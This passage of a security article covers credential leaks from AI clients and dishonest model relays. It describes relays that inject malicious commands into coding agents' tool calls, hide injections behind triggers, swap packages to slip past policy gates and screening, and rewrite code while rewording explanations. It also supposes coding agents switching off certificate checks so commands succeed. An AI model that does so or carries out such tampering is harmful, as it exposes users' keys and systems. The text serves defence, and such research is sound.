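Installations where the proxy reaches the Coder server within one machine are effectively unaffected. Many installations may work this way, because the proxy runs inside Coder's own server process, according to Coder's *Setup*, which uses the product's newer name, AI Gateway Proxy. But the proxy connects to the server's configured address, which in a large organisation may belong to a load balancer on another machine. The traffic would then leave the machine and come back.

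Anthropic's security team reported the flaw. The fix applies the secure settings in every configuration. Versions 2.30 and 2.31 have no patch, so their users have to upgrade to 2.32.7 or later. Versions 2.29 and earlier don't contain the proxy. The CVE Program's *Coder's AI Bridge Proxy skips TLS certificate verification in default configuration* (2026) includes CISA's assessment of 8 July, which found no exploitation.

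### Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK

Customers of Amazon's cloud use the SageMaker SDK to put models into service. One of the programs it can set up for this is Triton, a server that loads models and answers requests to them. Safety's *SageMaker Python SDK has Insecure TLS Configuration* (2026) traces the flaw to `model.py` in the SDK's Triton folder. A line in that file replaced the function that creates Python's default HTTPS settings with one that creates settings without verification:

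`ssl._create_default_https_context = ssl._create_unverified_context`

The replacement took effect when a program imported the Triton model code. It then applied to Python's built-in HTTPS functions throughout the process, even in code unrelated to SageMaker. It did not affect the requests and httpx libraries, which create their own settings, so the advisories' description of the check as "globally" disabled is slightly too broad.

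The data the client receives poses a greater danger here than the data it sends. An attacker between the container (the isolated environment in which Triton runs) and a download server could substitute a different model or software dependency. According to GCVE's *SageMaker Python SDK has Insecure TLS Configuration* (2026), this could let the attacker run code in the container. Checking the download against a digest obtained in advance would have exposed the substitution even without a certificate check.

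The severity scores differ because the assessors disagree about the consequences. Amazon's own scores, given in GCVE's *TLS disabled by default in select aws/sagemaker-python-sdk configurations* (2026), are 5.9 on the older scale and 8.2 on the newer one, and cover only tampering. OSV's *SageMaker Python SDK has Insecure TLS Configuration* (2026) lists 8.7, which also covers data theft and loss of service but is based on an attacker who already has some access. The 8.7 score seems closer to what an attacker running code in the container could do, though the prior access requirement fits badly with an attack from the network.

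Amazon apparently turned off the check to get past certificate errors when downloading models from public sources, according to a summary of its bulletin in thenote.app's *Security Findings in SageMaker Python SDK*. Public download sites normally have valid certificates, so the cause may have been a missing or outdated trust store in the container. The change also helped customers who download models from internal servers with self-signed certificates. The advisory recommends that these customers add their private CA to the container image, and that anyone who has copied the SDK's code fix their copy.

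*CVE-2026-1778*, from CVE Reports, labels the exploit status as proof of concept, but the attack it describes is explicitly hypothetical. CISA recorded no exploitation on 3 February. GCVE's record also includes an automated forecast from 30 August that put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.2%.

### How common the fault is

Programmers have been making this mistake for a long time. In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev and colleagues tested software other than browsers by intercepting its connections. They found broken certificate validation in Amazon's EC2 library for Java, in Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries, in several online shopping carts and in a mobile banking app. They mostly blamed the confusing interfaces of the SSL libraries that programmers had to use.

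One of their examples involves the same cURL option as Emlog. An Amazon payment library set `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to `true`, evidently to turn the hostname check on. PHP passes `true` to cURL as 1, which at the time made cURL check only that the certificate contained some name. Checking that the name matched the host required 2. Current versions of cURL treat 1 and 2 alike. SentinelOne's written advice for Emlog is to set both options to `true`, which would have caused the same error in 2012 versions of cURL, but its sample code correctly uses 2.

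Clearer interfaces help with mistakes of that kind, but all three of the 2026 products used settings that plainly switch verification off.

The best recent count comes from Android apps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Okara*, chose 20,000 popular apps from Google Play and 20,000 from AppChina, a large Chinese app store, in their latest versions as of March 2025. A vision-language model operated each app by tapping, typing and scrolling, so that it would open as many connections as possible. The researchers routed the traffic through their own server, which could intercept it with three kinds of certificate:

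1. A certificate from a CA that the phone does not trust.
2. A certificate from a trusted CA for a different domain.
3. A certificate from a CA that the researchers had added to the phone's trust store.

The first two expose real faults. The third tests for certificate pinning, and a client that accepts this certificate is following the normal rules. Few apps pin certificates, so counting every missing pin as a vulnerability would probably have made the study's headline figure far higher.

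That figure is 8,374 vulnerable apps out of 37,349, or 22.42%. Some of the faults affected logins or code delivery, and the median vulnerable app had been vulnerable for more than 1,300 days. Recurring errors included flawed hostname checks and empty trust managers. A trust manager is the part of an Android app that decides whether to accept a certificate, and an empty one accepts every certificate. Yang and colleagues attributed 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries, so many developers had probably inherited the fault, much as Coder did from goproxy.

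Before the large scan, a researcher tested the 100 most popular AppChina apps by hand and found 69 of them vulnerable. Within those 69 apps, only 487 of 2,859 app-server combinations (about 17%) were vulnerable. An app can therefore verify most of its connections properly and still count as vulnerable because of one advertising library.

The Android results show that this fault persists for years in popular software, even on a platform that checks certificates by default, but they don't give a rate for AI clients. Android developers typically break the check by writing their own trust manager in Java or Kotlin, whereas most AI clients use Python, JavaScript or Go, where a single option can disable it. A scan of app stores would miss Emlog, Coder's proxy and the SageMaker SDK because they all run on servers or in containers. The Android count doesn't separate connections that carry a valuable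 key from those that carry only usage statistics, while an AI client's main connection nearly always carries a key.

### Code and commands written by AI

Coding agents could make this fault more common. When a download fails, an agent gets the same certificate error a person would. Its training data contains many examples of the one-line fix that turns off the check, and that fix makes the command succeed, which is usually what the user asked for. The safe fix, trusting the company's root certificate, can take more work because the agent may not know where the certificate is kept.

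This argument about incentives doesn't establish how often agents disable verification. Stories of agents adding `verify=False` wouldn't establish it either, because people are unlikely to report cases where an agent left verification on. The advisories for the three 2026 flaws don't attribute the faulty code to AI, and the faults that Georgiev and colleagues found are older than coding agents.

A useful experiment would give an agent an ordinary programming task that requires connecting to a server with a certificate from a private CA, and leave the CA's root certificate somewhere on the machine. The researchers could count how often the agent adds the CA, stops to ask, or turns off the certificate check. They should count commands and code separately. If an agent runs cURL once with `-k`, it exposes one transfer, which is serious if the transfer is an installation script. If it writes `verify=False`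 into a program, it exposes everyone who later uses that program.

Companies can reduce the temptation by installing their root certificate in the agent's environment beforehand, so the error never appears.

### Detecting a missing check

A static analysis tool reads source code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as `verify=False` in Python or `InsecureSkipVerify: true` in Go. CodeAnt AI recommends rules that block insecure TLS options from production builds. Such rules take little effort and would have caught Emlog's flaw, because the two disabled options were visible in the source code.

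The other two flaws are harder to find this way. Coder didn't replace a library's insecure default, so a tool that scanned only Coder's own code might have found nothing to flag. The line in the SageMaker SDK assigns the function `ssl._create_unverified_context` to another name without calling it, so a rule that looks only for calls would miss it. Static rules also can't detect an environment variable set when the program starts.

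A more reliable method is to run the client against a server with a bad certificate and check that the connection fails. The first two certificates from the Android study are a good start, and an expired one would be a useful addition. Most AI clients let the user configure the provider's address, so a developer can point the client at a test server and give it a dummy API key. For the wrong-name test, the developer can create a private CA, add it to the client's trust store, and issue a certificate for another host. The client passes if it reports an error and the server never receives the dummy key.

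The test also needs a case with a correct certificate, in which the connection must succeed. Otherwise a client that fails to connect because of a mistyped address would appear to be checking certificates.

Judging by the three flaws, the test should use the default configuration, because testing Coder's proxy with an upstream proxy would have missed its flaw. It should run after the program has loaded all its optional parts, because importing one file changed the SageMaker SDK's behaviour. It should also cover each kind of connection separately, including streaming, image requests, searches, tool servers and downloads, because four functions in Emlog each needed repair.

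Even a thorough test can miss connections it never triggers. With the settings Yang and colleagues chose for their large scan, their tool detected 90% of the apps a researcher had found vulnerable by hand, but only 43% of the vulnerable combinations of app and server. A developer who fixes one unverified connection should therefore search the rest of the code for others.

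## When the certificate is valid but the address is wrong

A client that performs every check in the TLS handshake verifies that the server controls the requested name, but not that the name belongs to the company the user has in mind. If someone changes the address in the client's settings from api.modelhost.example to api.coffee.example, the owner of coffee.example can present a genuine certificate for the new address. The client accepts it because the names match, then sends the API key to the owner of coffee.example.

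Getting such a certificate requires no deception. CAs mostly check only that an applicant controls the domain, usually by asking them to publish a given value on its web server or in its DNS records. (DNS, the Domain Name System, translates host names into numerical addresses.) Some certificates also name a company, but the usual TLS libraries don't compare that name with anything.

### Redirection by a project file

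Most AI clients let users change the provider's address, often because a company sends its traffic through its own relay. Claude Code reads the address from the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which a project can set in `.claude/settings.json`. Anyone who downloads the project also gets that file.

Until December 2025, Claude Code sent several requests to the project's address to set up the session before asking developers whether they trusted a new folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) discovered this at the security firm Check Point and described it in *Caught in the Hook*. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages, and each carried the user's API key. A hostile repository could therefore collect the key of anyone who started Claude Code in it, whatever they answered.

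NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* confirms that the flaw affected versions before 2.0.65, which contains the fix. Check Point demonstrated the attack, and MITRE (2026) lists no known exploitation as of 21 January 2026, when the advisory appeared. The severity score of 5.3 seems low. It is based on the assumption that little confidential data is at risk, but Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could also give access to files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace.

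Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it contacts the API. The project can still choose the address.

### What a trust prompt leaves open

Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) describes July 2026 tests of six later versions, up to 2.1.220. Claude Code trusts a folder if the user has ever trusted a folder above it, so a project downloaded into a trusted home directory opens without a prompt. It also shows no new prompt when the settings change, so a developer might trust a harmless repository in May and receive a new API address with a routine update in June.

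In Backslash's test of a trusted folder, three requests reached the researchers' server with the user's login token attached. Scripted mode, which automated build servers use, never shows a prompt. In that mode, the token leaked even when Claude Code had never opened the folder before.

Anthropic rated the report "Informative", arguing that anyone who can set variables in a user's shell already controls the machine. Backslash agrees. But the argument doesn't apply to a project file, because an attacker can change one by getting one edit accepted into a shared repository.

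Backslash says a thief could use the login token to run models and open sessions as the user, but could not take over the account because the token's permissions don't include creating API keys. Backslash only read the list of permissions and never tried to use the token, so it did not test that limit.

Even when a prompt appears, many people may accept it without thinking. Gal Weizman of Forever Security claims that agents are unusable in untrusted projects, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'", according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the prompts' design encourages the habit. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all preselect the option to trust.

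The prompt is also the wrong check for this attack, because a developer can reasonably trust a project's code without wanting to send a login token to an address the project picked. Backslash proposes a separate prompt that names the destination before the client sends a credential to any non-default address. Companies with their own relay would presumably need to approve it only once. In scripted mode, where nobody can answer a prompt, the client would have to refuse unless the user had already approved the address.

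The open-source personal assistant OpenClaw took a stricter approach to a similar flaw. A project could redirect requests meant for the model provider MiniMax, along with the API key, by setting a variable in a `.env` file, a text file of environment variables. OSV's *CVE-2026-44992* (2026) lists versions from 2026.4.5 up to the fix in 2026.4.20 as affected. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the assistant now blocks that variable in project files, and the affected code no longer takes its address from the environment. This protects even users who accept every prompt, but a team can no longer share a legitimate address through a project's `.env` file.

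Other agents will probably have similar flaws. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that every current agent reads its configuration from files, though each vendor can fix the problem in its own product. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex also used to load a project's `.env` and configuration files without the user's approval, which let a hostile repository run commands.

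### Discovery on the local network

An attacker can also supply a wrong address without changing any file. OpenClaw's phone and desktop apps connect to a central program called the Gateway, which often runs on the user's computer. The apps can find the Gateway through Bonjour, the system laptops use to find printers, by listening for its announcements on the local network. Bonjour doesn't authenticate the records in an announcement, which include a service record with the host and port, and text (TXT) records that can contain anything the sender chooses.

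NVD's *CVE-2026-26327 Detail* describes how versions before 2026.2.14 relied on the text records. The iOS and macOS apps took the Gateway's host and port from them. The iOS and Android apps also let a certificate fingerprint in a text record replace one they had stored earlier. On an iPhone, an attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker joins the café's network and announces a Gateway. The text records give the attacker's host and port, and the fingerprint of a certificate the attacker made.
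2. The app replaces its stored fingerprint with the new one and connects to the attacker's machine.
3. That machine presents the attacker's certificate. It matches the fingerprint, so the app sends the token or password for the user's real Gateway.

The app compared the certificate with a pin, but the attacker had supplied the pin, so the databases classify the flaw differently. GitHub filed it as a failure to verify the authenticity of data, whereas Snyk's *Improper Certificate Validation Affecting openclaw package* (2026) treats it as a fault in certificate validation.

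GCVE's *OpenClaw allows unauthenticated discovery TXT records to steer routing and TLS pinning* (2026) lists the repairs. The apps now give the service record priority over the text records. This probably adds little by itself, because an attacker who announces a false Gateway writes both. More importantly, an announcement can no longer replace a stored pin. On a first connection, the phone apps show the fingerprint and prompt the user to confirm it, which helps only if the user compares it with the fingerprint on the Gateway's own machine.

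Few people were at risk, because the phone apps were still test versions outside the app stores, and the advisories report no attacks. But OpenClaw had to fix three related flaws in its releases of March 2026:

- The command-line client followed text records even when it could not find the announced service, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35659* (2026).
- The setup program saved a Gateway it had discovered without asking the user, according to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026).
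- The macOS app accepted DNS answers from any machine on the user's private network, according to GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026).

### Lookalike domains and false registry entries

An attacker can register a lookalike domain such as model-host.example, get a valid certificate for it, and put the address in a tutorial or a sample configuration. CAs don't reject a name for resembling someone else's. A browser shows the address on every visit, but an AI client reads it from a settings file that the user may never open again.

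The attacker may not need a convincing domain name. In August 2026, Amazon's scanner found a package called anthropic-setup on the npm registry. It posed as a setup helper and asked for the user's API key. It then wrote a new API address into the user's Claude Code settings, so Claude Code sent every prompt and the key to a site on vercel.app, as OSV's *Malicious code in anthropic-setup (npm)* (2026) explains. Vercel is a hosting company that gives its customers' sites valid certificates. This was a real attack, though OSV gives no number of victims.

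A folder prompt would not have helped, because the address was in the user's own settings. Removing the package would presumably leave the address in place, so victims need to correct the settings as well as replace the key.

Registries can also make a false entry look official. Another npm package imitated Claude Code and sent users' conversations and login data to an attacker. According to MyBroadband, npm does not verify the GitHub repository shown beside a package, though many users think it does.

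### Identifying an MCP server

A remote MCP server identifies itself with a certificate like any other server. If it also requires a login, MCP's specification prescribes OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. Under the 2025 revisions of the specification, the login works like this:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points it to a metadata file.
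2. The file names an authorization server, which is the service that handles logins and issues tokens.
3. The client sends the user there to log in, and states in a field called `resource` which MCP server the token is for.
4. The authorization server issues a token, and the client sends it to the MCP server with each request. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other server, and must not pass its own on to other services.

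A token's audience is the server it is meant for. Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar server and a malicious notes server that use the same login service. Without the audience rule, the operator of the notes server could use the token it receives to read the calendar. The rule prevents this if the calendar server checks each token's audience and rejects tokens meant for other servers.

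Checking a token's audience doesn't help if the client sends the calendar server's token to an attacker's address, because the attacker can then use it at the server it was issued for. VPNCentral's *Claude Code MCP Traffic Can Be Hijacked to Steal OAuth Tokens* describes an attack in which a malicious npm package edits the file where Claude Code stores the addresses of MCP servers. Clients can limit the damage by storing each token with the address it belongs to and never sending it elsewhere, but code that can edit the address file may also be able to edit the file that holds the tokens.

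MCP's official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, verifies the names under which publishers list their servers. To publish under io.github.alice, a publisher has to log in to GitHub as alice. To publish under example.modelhost, they have to prove control of modelhost.example through a DNS record or a file on its website.

| Evidence | What it proves | What an attacker can still do |
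|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate | The operator controls the host name | Register a similar name |
| Metadata file | The operator of that name chose this login service | Choose a login service of their own |
| Token audience | The token is for one particular server | Use it at that server after intercepting it |
| Verified registry name | The publisher controlled the GitHub account or domain at the time | Publish a harmful server under a name of their own |

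None of this evidence proves that the operator is honest, and a server's tool definitions can change after the user has approved them. The user still has to find out which name is the vendor's from another source, such as the vendor's documentation.

### A certificate issued to the wrong party

The client can also have the right name and still reach an attacker if a CA has issued a certificate for that name to the wrong person. For example, an attacker who breaks into the provider's DNS account can point api.modelhost.example at their own server, pass the CA's automatic check and receive a genuine certificate.

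Diverting the CA's traffic during the check has the same effect. In February 2022, thieves rerouted internet traffic meant for the South Korean company Kakao and obtained a certificate for one of its hosts. They then served an altered script to users of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap and stole about $1.9 million. Since September 2025, CAs have had to confirm their checks from several network locations, which makes a local diversion much less useful.

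Sometimes the CA makes the mistake itself. One of SSL.com's validation methods sent a code to an email address that the applicant had listed in their domain's DNS records. In April 2025 a researcher listed an address at aliyun.com, an Alibaba domain that also offers webmail. After the researcher entered the code, SSL.com wrongly recorded them as controlling aliyun.com and issued them a certificate for it. SSL.com revoked that certificate and ten others issued through the same fault.

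Domain owners can reduce this risk with a CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record, a DNS record that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. CAs must check it before issuing a certificate. If modelhost.example listed only Northgate, SSL.com would have to refuse a request for that name. But an attacker who controls the domain's DNS can change the record.

Certificate Transparency helps owners discover wrongly issued certificates. CAs submit their certificates to public logs that anyone can search, designed so that nobody can quietly remove an entry. The logs help only if somebody monitors them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025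 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. It found no sign of abuse.

Major browsers reject public certificates that come without proof of logging. Python, Node.js, Go and cURL don't check for this proof by default, so most AI clients would accept a certificate missing from every log. These clients also rarely check whether a certificate has been revoked, so a wrongly issued one can keep working against them until it expires.

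### Restricting where credentials can go

The strictest safeguard against a wrong address is a fixed list of endpoints in the client's code. This suits an app that contacts only one provider, but a general coding agent also has to support company relays and self-hosted models. A reasonable compromise is to build in the official hosts and require the user's approval for any other. Claude Code already makes this distinction for Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device. According to Anthropic, Claude Code turns the feature off when the API address is not api.anthropic.com.

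Settings that projects can't override are more flexible, but the order of precedence matters. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the sources for Claude Code, from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings from the user's organisation
2. Settings given on the command line
3. The user's private settings for one project
4. The project's shared settings
5. The user's general settings

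A developer who puts the correct address in their general settings is not protected, because the project's file overrides those settings. Giving the address on the command line should work, but the developer has to do this every time. An organisation can set it once in the managed settings, which Anthropic says user and project settings cannot override.

Anthropic could protect everyone else by ignoring `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in project files. It already ignores some variables there, including one that sets the destination for detailed logs and another that adjusts the timing of screen-reader output. There seems to be more reason to ignore the API address than either of these, although teams that share a relay address through project files would have to distribute it another way.

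An outbound network allowlist, which blocks connections to all but approved hosts, works even if the client's settings are wrong. It would stop a key from going to an unapproved server, but Backslash warns that it doesn't help if the attacker uses a host already on the list. A company that allows all of vercel.app because its developers publish websites there would have let the anthropic-setup traffic through. An allowlist of names also doesn't detect a wrongly issued certificate, because the name is correct. If the office firewall enforces the allowlist, it doesn't cover a laptop used outside the office.

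Allowlists are most practical on automated build servers, which typically need to reach only a few known hosts, such as the model provider, the code repository and a package registry. Claude Code also runs without a trust prompt on these servers.

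## Relays between the agent and the model provider

Some developers send their agent's traffic through a relay, also called a router or gateway. They do this to use one API key for all providers, to switch models when one is down, to pay less, or to reach models that a provider doesn't sell in their country. Trust prompts and network allowlists don't stop a dishonest relay, because the user has already approved its address.

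### Two connections, both with valid certificates

If a developer points a coding agent at api.tokenbazaar.example, a fictional relay, to use a model from modelhost.example, each request crosses two TLS connections.

| | Agent to relay | Relay to provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the certificate | The agent | The relay |
| Name in the certificate | api.tokenbazaar.example | api.modelhost.example |
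| Key that pays for the request | Usually one the relay issued | The relay's provider key, or the user's own |

Both certificates are genuine and both names match, but the relay is one end of each connection. It decrypts the request, reads the model name, and encrypts the request again for the provider. In between, it holds the prompt, the source files and any passwords in them as plain text. The relay also decrypts the response, so it can replace a command in a tool call before encrypting the response for the agent.

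Certificate pinning doesn't protect the agent from the relay, because the agent would pin the relay's own key. Careful certificate checking by the relay doesn't either. Coder's proxy skipped that check, but fixing it only kept outsiders off the connection between the proxy and the provider.

The developer may not know how many relays are involved. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, buys access from an aggregator, which uses the commercial relay OpenRouter. All three can read and change the traffic, but the developer's settings contain only the reseller's address.

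### Tests of 428 relays

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and in shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they tested each relay in four stages:

1. They registered an account and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the relay in an isolated environment, on tasks that call for shell commands, package installations and file changes.
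3. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

They also exposed planted credentials to the relays. These included canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service AWS, which exist only to reveal that someone has used them, and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

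| Behaviour | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays | All 428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) | 9 (2.1%) |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) | 17 (4.0%) |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |

These attacks were real, although the victims were researchers and the wallet held less than $50. The researchers counted an injection only if the relay had changed a tool call to use a command or dependency that an attacker controlled.

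One of the two relays with triggers did not attack during the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking for approval, and only in Rust or Go projects. A developer who tested either relay with ten simple requests would have found nothing wrong.

The 2.1% applies only to the study's sample, which came mostly from Chinese-language markets and communities. Two open-source templates account for most of the free relays. The study left out company-run and invitation-only relays and did not test large services such as OpenRouter. It also counted every relay equally, whether it had three customers or thousands.

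The higher percentage among the paid relays also doesn't show that they are worse than the free ones. Even if the 28 paid relays had been a random sample, one case among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%, at 95% confidence.

The sample may contain more dishonest relays than the study found. The tests may not have set off every trigger, and they would not detect a relay that copies a password but never uses it. But a relay that passed on a planted credential may not have stolen it, since someone further along the chain could have used it.

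### Leaked keys and decoy relays

An honest relay can still expose its users if it buys access from someone else. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in Chinese forums and in chat groups that relay operators frequent. Strangers used the key for 100 million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) and more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether those who picked up the key were relay operators.

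Weak decoy relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Outsiders then built the decoys into working relay chains. About two billion tokens passed through them, along with 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

The researchers could have inserted shell commands into all 440 sessions. In the 401 autonomous sessions, the agent would have run them without asking for approval. The developers presumably did not know about the servers that were sending instructions to their agents.

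### A newer sample of 20 relays

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions and confirmed no malicious additions.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result. If each relay had a 2.1% chance of injecting code, a sample of 20 would contain no such relay about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰ ≈ 0.65). The samples also differ, because Wu and colleagues chose relays with English websites that accept credit cards or PayPal. The researchers sent separate requests and never executed a tool call, so they would not have triggered an injection that occurs only in autonomous sessions. They warn against pooling their rates with those from the earlier study.

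Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. An agent should therefore enforce this restriction itself by discarding any tool call it didn't allow.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one, the account balance showed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The relay may have inflated the count, or it may have added hidden text to the prompt. Hidden text would be more worrying, since it could contain instructions to the model, but the customer can't tell which happened.

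Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is consistent with some cheap relays substituting a weaker model. But the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and altered settings or instructions could also explain the different answers.

### Screening tool calls on the developer's machine

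Developers can inspect tool calls before the agent executes them. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences on data they generated themselves, and Crosley reports the results.

A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious commands in the test and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless ones. But attackers who knew about the gate got past it every time by hosting the malicious file on an allowed domain or planting a script that a harmless-looking command ran later.

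The gate needs the package list as well as the domain list. A relay can change `pip install requests` to `pip install reqeusts`, a misspelled name that an attacker has registered. The command still downloads from the usual Python registry, so a check on domains alone would let it through.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how suspicious it looks. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections, but only about half of the package swaps and of the injections hidden behind triggers. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which is a lot for an agent that may run hundreds of commands a day. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the package swaps.

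After an attack, investigators can use a log of requests and responses to identify which sessions and keys passed through the relay, although logging does not prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes.

Allowlists performed much worse in an experiment from the July 2026 paper *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* Researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls and injected each into recordings of three programming tasks. A list of allowed domains and packages blocked only 31% to 44% of the injections, depending on how the relay disguised them. Harmless actions made up 30% to 44% of what the list blocked.

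The main reason for the gap is probably the choice of attacks. The earlier test contained only downloads and package installations, which the gate checks for. In the July set, 123 of the 400 injections created or edited files, and some simply added bugs, which a list of domains can't detect.

A second language model acting as reviewer blocked 39% to 64% of disguised attacks, depending on the model and the disguise. The reviewer in that test connected directly to its provider, but the agents' own automatic reviews went through the relay, so they were also open to tampering.

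The researchers tested built-in modes in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and none of them blocked any injections. Claude Code's plan mode, which is supposed to be read-only, failed because it only instructs the model not to make changes, and the relay altered the response after the model wrote it. The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the results don't show how many injections an attentive user would catch.

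### Tampering that passes the tests

Even an attentive user may miss a change that looks like ordinary code. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a relay rewrite one part of a tool call, such as a line in a file edit. The relay then used the customer's own key to have the same model reword the surrounding explanation to match.

In one case, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's code used the function `conditional_escape`, which makes untrusted text safe to show on a page. The relay replaced it with `mark_safe`, which makes Django skip that step, so an attacker could run their own script in visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the edit, all the unit tests passed, and it reported a verified fix.

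The researchers repeated this kind of tampering with five models on Django bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. A hidden test checked whether the code was secure.

| | Without tampering | With tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Django: code passed the public tests | 58.1% | 51.7% |
| Django: code failed the hidden security test | 10.5% | 69.0% |
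| APPS: code passed the public tests | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| APPS: code that passed the public tests but failed the hidden one | 0% | 99.7% |

The paper's introduction describes the Django result as a 69.0% failure rate with the public tests still passing. That overstates it, since only 51.7% of the code passed the public tests. Given the two totals, between 21% and 52% of the code passed the public tests but failed the security test. The APPS figure is more informative because it counts only code that passed the public tests.

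The attack also works outside programming. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the relay made the agent do something the attacker wanted in 89.1% of tasks. Direct prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the model reads, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions, which the relay doesn't require.

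Luo and colleagues also claim that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use the arrangement they attacked, in which users supply their own key or provider address. In their survey of the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, the option made sense for 25, and 23 of those offered it, which is 92%. A figure of 88% would require 22. More importantly, the survey counted applications that support the arrangement, not people who use it. OpenRouter is also a relay itself, so applications popular there are especially likely to support relays.

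### Signing the tool calls

The agent could detect all of this tampering if the provider signed its tool calls. Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c. A gateway in front of the model signs each response, and a small program beside the agent, called the shim, checks the signature before the agent acts. They based the design on DKIM, a standard that has mail servers sign outgoing email so that the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

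The gateway signs a short record:

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn within it, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent executes, and H computes a digest. The function κ, explained below, puts the data into a standard form. The shim builds its own record from the request it sent and the response it received, and accepts the response only if the two records match and the signature is valid.

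Each part of the record blocks a different attack. If the relay changes a command, the digest of *c* no longer matches. If it sends the provider its own question and returns the signed answer to the agent, the digest of *q* is wrong. If it replays an old answer, the session or turn is wrong.

Signing the exact bytes of the response would cause false alarms, because relays often reorder a response's fields or change its spacing when they unpack and rewrite it. The function κ therefore keeps only the tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the stated reason the model stopped. It writes these in one fixed format, so harmless formatting changes don't alter the digest.

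A relay could also delete the signature so that the shim treats the provider as one that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim stores the provider's public key in advance, together with the rule that this provider always signs, and treats a missing signature as an error. The key and the rule have to reach the shim by a route the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or the shim's signed installer. A user who gets the shim from the relay's operator has no protection.

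The system rejected every tampered response in the tests and added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. Luo and colleagues report this as 0.0167% of the model's response time, but their median response took almost 18 seconds. For a one-second response, it would be about 0.3%, which is still negligible.

In one test, none of the 694 genuine responses set off a false alarm. However, the tests covered only changes in field order and spacing, not relays that reassemble streamed responses or translate between providers' formats. Translation is one of the main reasons to use a relay, so whether the design works with such relays is probably the biggest open question about it. The gateway also belonged to the researchers, so nobody has yet tried the design with a provider's own signatures.

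The signature doesn't cover the explanatory text around the tool calls, so a relay could still add a sentence advising the developer to switch off a safeguard.

### Checking the relay before sending anything

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues designed, runs the part of the relay that handles plain text in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer where even the computer's operator can't read or change what happens. The operator still manages accounts and billing outside the enclave. AEGIS does not need the provider's help.

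The client needs proof that the enclave is running the right program. The hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement that includes a digest of the loaded program. A small program on the developer's machine, called the sidecar, checks it before sending any request:

1. Once per release, the developer or someone they trust reads the enclave's source code, builds it and confirms that the digest matches the one the operator has published in a public log. The sidecar stores this digest.
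2. At the start of a session, the sidecar sends the enclave a new random number.
3. The enclave returns an attestation containing the program's digest, the random number and a digest of the certificate for the current TLS connection.
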